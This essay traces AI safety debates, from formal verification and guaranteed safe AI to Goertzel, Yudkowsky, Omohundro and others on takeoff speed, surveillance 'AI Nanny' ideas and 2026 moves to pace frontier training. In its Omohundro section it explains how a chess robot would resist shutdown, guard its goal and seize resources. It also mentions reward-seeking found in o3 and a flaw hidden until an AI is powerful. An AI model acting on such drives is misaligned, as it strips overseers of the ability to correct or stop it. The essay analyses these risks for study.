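### What people can prove about AI now

One can sometimes prove something about a trained network without explaining it. Suppose part of a network takes two sensor readings, x and y, computes 2x − y, and sounds an alarm if the result is above 1. If x is between 0.9 and 1.1 and y is between 0.4 and 0.6, the smallest possible result is 2 × 0.9 − 0.6 = 1.2. The alarm will therefore sound for all of the infinitely many pairs of readings in those ranges, and proving this doesn't require knowing why training produced this formula and threshold.

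This method, which calculates the range of each result from the ranges of its inputs, quickly becomes less useful in a large network. Suppose a and b each lie between −1 and 1. One unit computes a + b and another computes a − b, so both results lie between −2 and 2. If a later unit adds them, the method gives a range of −4 to 4. The sum is 2a, which lies between −2 and 2, but the method does not account for the dependence between the two results. If each of twenty stages made the ranges twice as wide as necessary, the final ranges would be about a million times too wide. Better methods account for more of these dependencies but need much more computing.

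Computers have also become far better at proof. By 2026 AI agents had helped to complete formal proofs of the prime number theorem and of results about packing spheres in higher dimensions, contributing hundreds of thousands of lines of code for the proof checker Lean. Now that machines can write very long proofs and other machines can check them, Wilson's critics have a much weaker case for objecting that a proof about a large AI would be too long for anyone to write.

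Someone still has to state what the proof should establish. *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, a university lecture, distinguishes finding a proof from translating a mathematician's claim into formal language. Software can automatically reject a bad proof, but it can't verify that the formal claim means what the mathematician had in mind. Translation is manageable for a claim such as "the square root of 2 is irrational", because mathematicians agree on what the words mean. "This machine will not harm people" is far harder to translate, and a correct proof of a bad translation could make a dangerous machine look safe.

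Current proposals for guaranteed safe AI try to deal with this directly. They require a mathematical model of the world, a formal statement of which outcomes are acceptable, and a proof that the AI's actions will lead only to acceptable outcomes in that model, or at least with a high enough probability. Steve Omohundro, who helped develop this approach, has pointed out that formal verification already works for software, operating systems and chips. He wants makers of self-driving cars to publish safety certificates that a machine can check.

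A simple certificate might cover braking. Suppose a car travels at 20 metres a second, takes half a second to react, and can slow down by 5 metres a second each second. It covers 10 metres before it starts to brake and another 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres before it stops. A separate safety program could force the car to brake whenever a stationary obstacle in its path came within 50 metres. Engineers could then prove that the car would not hit an obstacle first detected beyond that distance, even if the rest of the driving was done by a neural network that nobody understood.

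That design is close to what Wilson had in mind, which was unpredictable behaviour within verified limits. The proof also depends on the model of the world. On an icy road that halves the braking force, the car would need 10 + 80 = 90 metres to stop, and the proof would give no protection. Engineers can allow for ice by measuring the road or assuming the worst, because they know what to measure. They have no comparable formula for harm to a person's freedom or happiness.

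AI might eventually help build the whole machine that Wilson wanted. A trained network could write a large program along with a proof that the program meets its specification, and people would need to trust only the proof checker and the specification. The program would still have to learn from the world what people are and what hurts them. In 2005 Loosemore asked to see a verified system do that kind of learning, and no one has shown him one yet.

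## Whether to go ahead without a guarantee

By 2005 nobody had proved that an AGI would be Friendly, and Loosemore thought nobody ever could. Goertzel thought people who hoped to build an AGI should go ahead anyway, provided they learned from weaker machines first and were prepared to hold back if the results were frightening.

### Goertzel's case for not waiting

In his 2004 essay on the Transcension, Goertzel argued that more theory would not settle the matter, because nobody knew how an AI's goals behave when it keeps rewriting itself. Researchers could study this seriously only once they had a reasonably intelligent machine that could modify itself. They might then find out whether an abstract principle such as joy, growth and choice lasts longer than a rule such as "Don't kill humans". For example, a team could give copies of one simple machine different goals, let each copy rewrite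 itself a thousand times, and compare the goals the copies end up with. Goertzel accepted that such experiments would have limited value, since the arrival of superhuman minds might make all their findings obsolete.

Goertzel thought waiting was also dangerous. He feared that nanotechnology or genetic engineering would eventually make it easy for a person of moderate intelligence to destroy all life on Earth. He did not expect people to give up these technologies, because each step towards them would bring benefits that most people wanted. He had grown up among Marxists and was sceptical that social reform could make humans much less destructive. He thought altering the human brain might do so, but that too many people would refuse.

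A small group could build an AGI, however, and it could protect everyone even if most people disliked the idea. Goertzel recognized that this advantage was hard to reconcile with the value he placed on choice, since he doubted that anyone could promise people the chance to go on living as they do now. Researchers could lie about this, try to persuade the public that the rewards justified the risk, or go ahead against most people's wishes. He chose persuasion, and was hopeful because people have eventually accepted nearly every technology.

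He therefore proposed that researchers study AI below the human level as quickly and carefully as they could, then present their findings to the public. If the dangers seemed acceptable compared with the other dangers, they would create AGIs as fast as possible and teach them ethics. If not, they would build a different kind of AI to hold everything back. "In either case: Hope for the best!" he wrote. He did not say what level of danger would be acceptable.

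Yudkowsky had also compared the risk of launching with the risk of waiting, and the answer depends heavily on what research can achieve in the meantime. Suppose that launching an AGI today carries a 20% chance of disaster, and that a successful launch would end the danger from other technologies. Each year of research removes a share r of the remaining AI risk p, but other technologies have a chance q of destroying us during that year. Waiting another year improves our chances only if

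p > q / (q + r − qr).

The table uses invented values for r and q.

| Share of AI risk that a year's research removes | Yearly risk from other technologies | Best time to launch |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | After 8 years |
| 10% | 0.1% | After 29 years |
| 2% | 1% | At once |

If research is slow, waiting for a guarantee mostly exposes people to other dangers. Goertzel thought that theory would progress slowly without working machines, and that experiments would speed it up. But this reasoning assumes that the experiments themselves are harmless.

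### Hard or soft takeoff

On 23 May 2003 Goertzel told the SL4 list that its main division was between members who thought a hard takeoff reasonably likely and those who expected a soft one. Hibbard quoted this remark three days later. Goertzel wrote that a soft takeoff would offer many obvious safeguards, including regulation and careful peer review, but a hard takeoff would not. He thought much of what the Singularity Institute said was more relevant to a hard takeoff. He expected a "semi-hard takeoff", which he did not find very reassuring.

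How quickly an AI gains power matters because an experiment is useful only if people survive the result and have time to act on it. Suppose an AI has a serious flaw, and its developers have a 20% chance of finding it in each month of study. If the AI takes three years to become too powerful to correct, they have about a 99.97% chance of finding the flaw in time. If it takes a month, they have a 20% chance, and if it takes a week, about 5%. Even three years will not help if the flaw stays hidden until the AI is powerful, as it does in Yudkowsky's story of the selfish pupil.

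Hibbard thought the first intelligent machines might be decades away, and that years or decades more would pass before their intelligence rose very quickly, partly because a superintelligent machine would need a lot of experience to develop good judgment. This would give the public time to become frightened and demand regulation, under which designers would have to convince inspectors that their machines were safe. Outlaw projects would be at a disadvantage because they would have to hide large computers and skilled staff. Hibbard admitted that regulation might fail, but he put the probability of an unsafe AI without regulation close to 1.

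He also thought that regulating AI before some project made a breakthrough would be counterproductive. That is reasonable if a breakthrough leaves years to write and enforce the rules, but a hard takeoff would not leave enough time.

Wilson was much less willing to rely on experiments. In October 2005 he told Loosemore that trying to design a motivational system by trial and error "will probably get everyone killed", and noted that Goertzel had long favoured similar experiments. He thought that both the experiments and applying their results to more powerful machines were dangerous.

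Engineers have learned from failed bridges and aircraft because most engineers survived the failures. A simple virtual creature with bad motives would not kill everyone either, so Wilson's warning seems too strong for the small experiments Loosemore described. It is more convincing for Goertzel's experiments, which needed machines intelligent enough to modify themselves. Nobody knew how intelligent such a machine had to be before it could take off, so a team that expected a soft takeoff could keep experimenting after it had stopped being safe, without realising it.

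### Does a machine need a lust for power to seize it?

Goertzel was not very worried that experimenters would create a power-hungry machine by accident, because he thought someone would probably have to program the lust for power deliberately.

In *The Basic AI Drives*, a paper for the AGI-08 conference, Omohundro (2007) argued that almost any sufficiently advanced AI would try to protect itself and acquire resources, even if it did not value power for its own sake. He called these tendencies drives because they would be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

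His example was a robot that only wants to play chess. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a talk from March 2008, explained how this harmless goal could lead to trouble:

- If someone switches the robot off, it will play no more chess, so it will try to stop them.
- If someone changes its goal, its future self may not bother with chess, so it will guard the goal.
- If it becomes more intelligent, it will play better from then on, so it will try to improve itself.
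- If it has more computers and energy, it can play more and better chess, so it will try to get them, whoever gets hurt.

Omohundro compared the result to "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". He did not think programmers could solve the problem by forbidding particular acts. If they made the robot feel sick at the thought of changing its own code, it might build another machine to run the improved code. He wanted designers to give such systems human values as well as intelligence.

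This is a strong reply to Goertzel's reassurance. A robot with nothing to lose has reason to resist being switched off even if its chance of success is only 1%. The argument is less worrying for a machine that has limited aims or acts mostly from habit. But, as Omohundro argued, its builders would have to make sure it stayed that way.

Goertzel objected to Omohundro's argument in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), an exchange with Luke Muehlhauser, then the executive director of the Singularity Institute. He said that the argument relied on evolution and would hold only if many separate AIs competed for resources. He doubted that the future would look like that and suggested that AIs might instead form a network of partly merged minds.

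This misses most of the argument. The chess robot has no rivals, and it resists being turned off because it cannot play chess when it is off. Omohundro had also distinguished self-improvement from evolution in his talk. Competition tends to remove only the weaknesses that rivals are already exploiting, whereas an AI that examines its own design can look for all its weaknesses.

Goertzel made a better objection in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012). Muehlhauser relied on a paper in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that certain intermediate aims are useful for a "wide range" of final goals. Goertzel pointed out that this does not show that the AIs people actually build are likely to have those aims. He also thought that a real mind would not have enough computing power to work out everything it did from explicit goals. Such a mind might drift away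 from a stupid goal, such as turning the universe into images of Mickey Mouse.

He admitted that he had no rigorous argument for this. The idea is also not entirely reassuring, because a mind that can drift away from a stupid goal can presumably drift away from a kind one. That year Goertzel himself advised giving an AGI explicit and fairly stable goals. This would make drift less likely, but also make the AGI more like the goal-seeking machines Omohundro had described.

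### The Singularity Steward

If research showed that self-modifying AGI was too dangerous, Goertzel's fallback in 2004 was to build an AI that would prevent anyone from creating a self-modifying one too soon. He called it a Singularity Steward or "AI Big Brother". It would be somewhat more intelligent than humans but have no interest in improving itself. Its goal would be to keep itself and humanity much as they were, apart from improvements such as less disease and hunger. Goertzel thought this would be much easier to build than an AI whose values had to survive endless self-modification.

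The steward would continue research slowly with selected scientists. Its hard-wired code would let them move towards superhuman intelligence only if the steward and the vast majority of people agreed. Meanwhile, life might be very pleasant. Goertzel imagined small city-states whose citizens had chosen to live in the same style, with no economic worries and plenty of time for mathematics, music and art.

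The steward would have to carry out surveillance, searching enormous amounts of data for people who might develop dangerous technology. Goertzel suggested that it might scan brains all over the world in real time for murderous thoughts and thoughts about self-modifying AI. In extreme cases, it might alter the brains of rebellious AGI researchers. He disliked the idea because it clashed with his values of growth, choice and happiness, but he thought it might still be the best option.

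Even a very accurate steward would accuse many innocent people. Suppose 1,000 of the world's eight billion people are plotting to build something dangerous, and the steward judges each person correctly 99.99% of the time. It would catch nearly all the plotters but also accuse about 800,000 innocent people, so only about one in 800 of the accused would be guilty. The steward could investigate further before acting, but this would mean watching those 800,000 people even more closely.

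Omohundro's argument raises a more basic problem, which is that the steward would have a reason to improve itself, since greater intelligence would make it better at catching plotters. Goertzel wanted it to do so only in the face of an external threat, such as an alien invasion. By 2012 he was calling the idea an AI Nanny, and that year he and Muehlhauser disagreed about whether such restraint was realistic. Muehlhauser expected an advanced AI to want to improve itself, as humans do. Goertzel thought a team could build a nanny well above human intelligence without designing it for radical self-modification. If Muehlhauser was right, the nanny would need the same stable values as the superhuman AI it was supposed to delay.

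Someone would also have to control the project. Goertzel thought the most likely builder was a powerful bloc pursuing its own interests. He hoped instead for a small, ethical group, perhaps a team of scientists or people within the United Nations, or for a worldwide network that combined everyone's thoughts with those of an AI. But in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt were deeply sceptical of "self-appointed elite groups", even saintly ones. They noted that an AGI Nanny would have to come to power ethically, but did not explain how it could.

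### Who has to prove what

In the exchange with Muehlhauser, Goertzel was angriest about what he called the "Scary Idea", the claim that an AGI built without a rigorous theory of Friendliness is almost certain to destroy humanity. He said people at the institute usually defended it by pointing out that a mind chosen at random would almost certainly not be Friendly. He replied that nobody was proposing to build a random mind. He wanted to give an AGI a roughly human-like architecture and good goals, then raise it with care. He complained that the institute's people would then retreat to saying there was some risk and it was better to be safe than sorry.

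Goertzel was right that the argument about random minds does not support near certainty. Muehlhauser conceded that the institute had never published a clear, formal argument for the Scary Idea that satisfied him. Goertzel said he would stop working on AGI if anyone gave him a rational argument that his work would probably destroy humanity.

He also admitted that he strongly believed OpenCog could reach human-level intelligence and would be benevolent if people raised it properly, but could defend only the claim that this seemed plausible. He observed that people can start a project on a rough intuition but need either an ironclad argument or a lot of hysteria to ban someone else's.

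That accurately describes how societies work, but it is a poor rule for dangerous projects. Suppose ten teams each build an AGI that has a 95% chance of being safe, and the risks are independent. The chance that all ten are safe is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Each team may think its own risk is worth taking, but together they create about a 40% chance of at least one disaster. The teams that most underestimate the danger are also the most likely to go ahead.

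### Why build sooner

Goertzel and Pitt gave up on guarantees and looked for ways to make a good outcome more likely. Several of their suggestions depended on a fairly slow takeoff. They wanted an AGI to have a built-in desire to consult people and other AGIs whenever it modified itself. They noted that this was almost the opposite of confining it in a box, a precaution others had suggested. Consulting others would slow the AGI's improvement but make it less likely to go wrong unnoticed.

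They also wanted several AGIs with similar ethics, so that if one began to behave badly, the others could correct it. They acknowledged that this would not help if the misbehaving AGI suddenly became far more powerful than the rest. AGIs with similar ethics could also make similar mistakes.

Their most surprising advice was to develop advanced AGI sooner rather than later. Computers and programming tools kept improving, so the same idea would lead to faster progress if pursued ten years later. Starting early would leave more time for ethical theory to keep up. By the same reasoning, a ban that only delayed the work could make the eventual takeoff more abrupt.

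This works if early research leaves the growth of computing power unchanged. But Goertzel and Pitt expected AGI to attract a lot of money once it did something exciting. Some of that money would buy faster computers and more programmers, so an early start could also make the dangerous stage arrive sooner. They hoped that more money would go to ethics as well, but work on ethics would have to advance as fast as everything else.

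They did not expect governments to slow the work. Before a dramatic success in AGI, they argued, a ban would be hard to define, since nobody could clearly tell early AGI from ordinary useful software. After such a success, countries would be too eager for the benefits to ban it. A ban that failed might be worse than none, because it would leave the field to countries that cared less about ethics.

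### Pacing the frontier in 2026

Goertzel has continued to oppose both demands for proof and predictions of certain doom. In May 2024 he replied to a proposal for guaranteed safe AI with a post titled *Provably Safe AGI is Potentially a Very Dangerous Concept*. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Goertzel replied with *Why "Everyone Dies" Gets AGI All Wrong*. He recalled that Yudkowsky had visited his company in 2000 to try to persuade its staff to stop building AGI, or at least to think very hard about safety. Goertzel accepted that nobody can be certain AGI will not cause human extinction, but called the leap from there to "everybody dies" a "tremendous failure of imagination". Clark (2025), in *Why Yudkowsky is probably wrong*, quoted a passage from Goertzel's reply with approval.

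In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on the leading AI companies to slow how fast they improve their models. *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* (Goertzel, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly added their names, while the White House pushed back. Days earlier, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) had reported that OpenAI wanted a slower race. Goertzel considered Amodei's proposal dubious, although in 2012 he had recommended slow progress through the early stages of self-improvement.

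In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei announced that his company, Anthropic, had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on making models more capable. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

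These decisions resemble Goertzel's conditional plan more than Yudkowsky's demand for a proof. Anthropic is going ahead without a proof but taking more time before it trains its next model. However, Goertzel wanted to learn from systems below the human level before deciding whether to go further, while Anthropic has to learn as its competitors carry on. Anthropic is also continuing its smaller-scale research. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

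AI is improving so quickly that even short delays are hard to use well. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by how long skilled humans need for the tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reported that this task length was doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software tasks, or growing roughly tenfold each year. At that rate, if researchers spend six months studying a model, the newest models will handle tasks about three times as long by the time they finish.

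This is much slower than the takeoff in hours that Yudkowsky asked designers to prepare for, and researchers have been able to learn from each generation of models. For example, tests found reward-seeking in o3, which is the kind of thing Goertzel hoped people would learn from early systems. But METR's trend does not rule out a hard takeoff later, since it measures how models perform on tasks, not what would happen if one could freely redesign itself.

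Some people want governments to impose a longer pause. Constantin (2026), in *DealBook AGI panel*, reported that the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks had called for a halt to frontier training, and that the entrepreneur Max Hodak had objected that a ban would mean "an exhaustive surveillance state". Goertzel's steward also involved that kind of surveillance, but a training ban could start with something less intrusive. As long as frontier training requires huge data centres, inspectors can monitor those instead of people's thoughts. If the same training later becomes possible on ordinary computers, inspectors will have to monitor many more people, which will make Hodak's objection much stronger.
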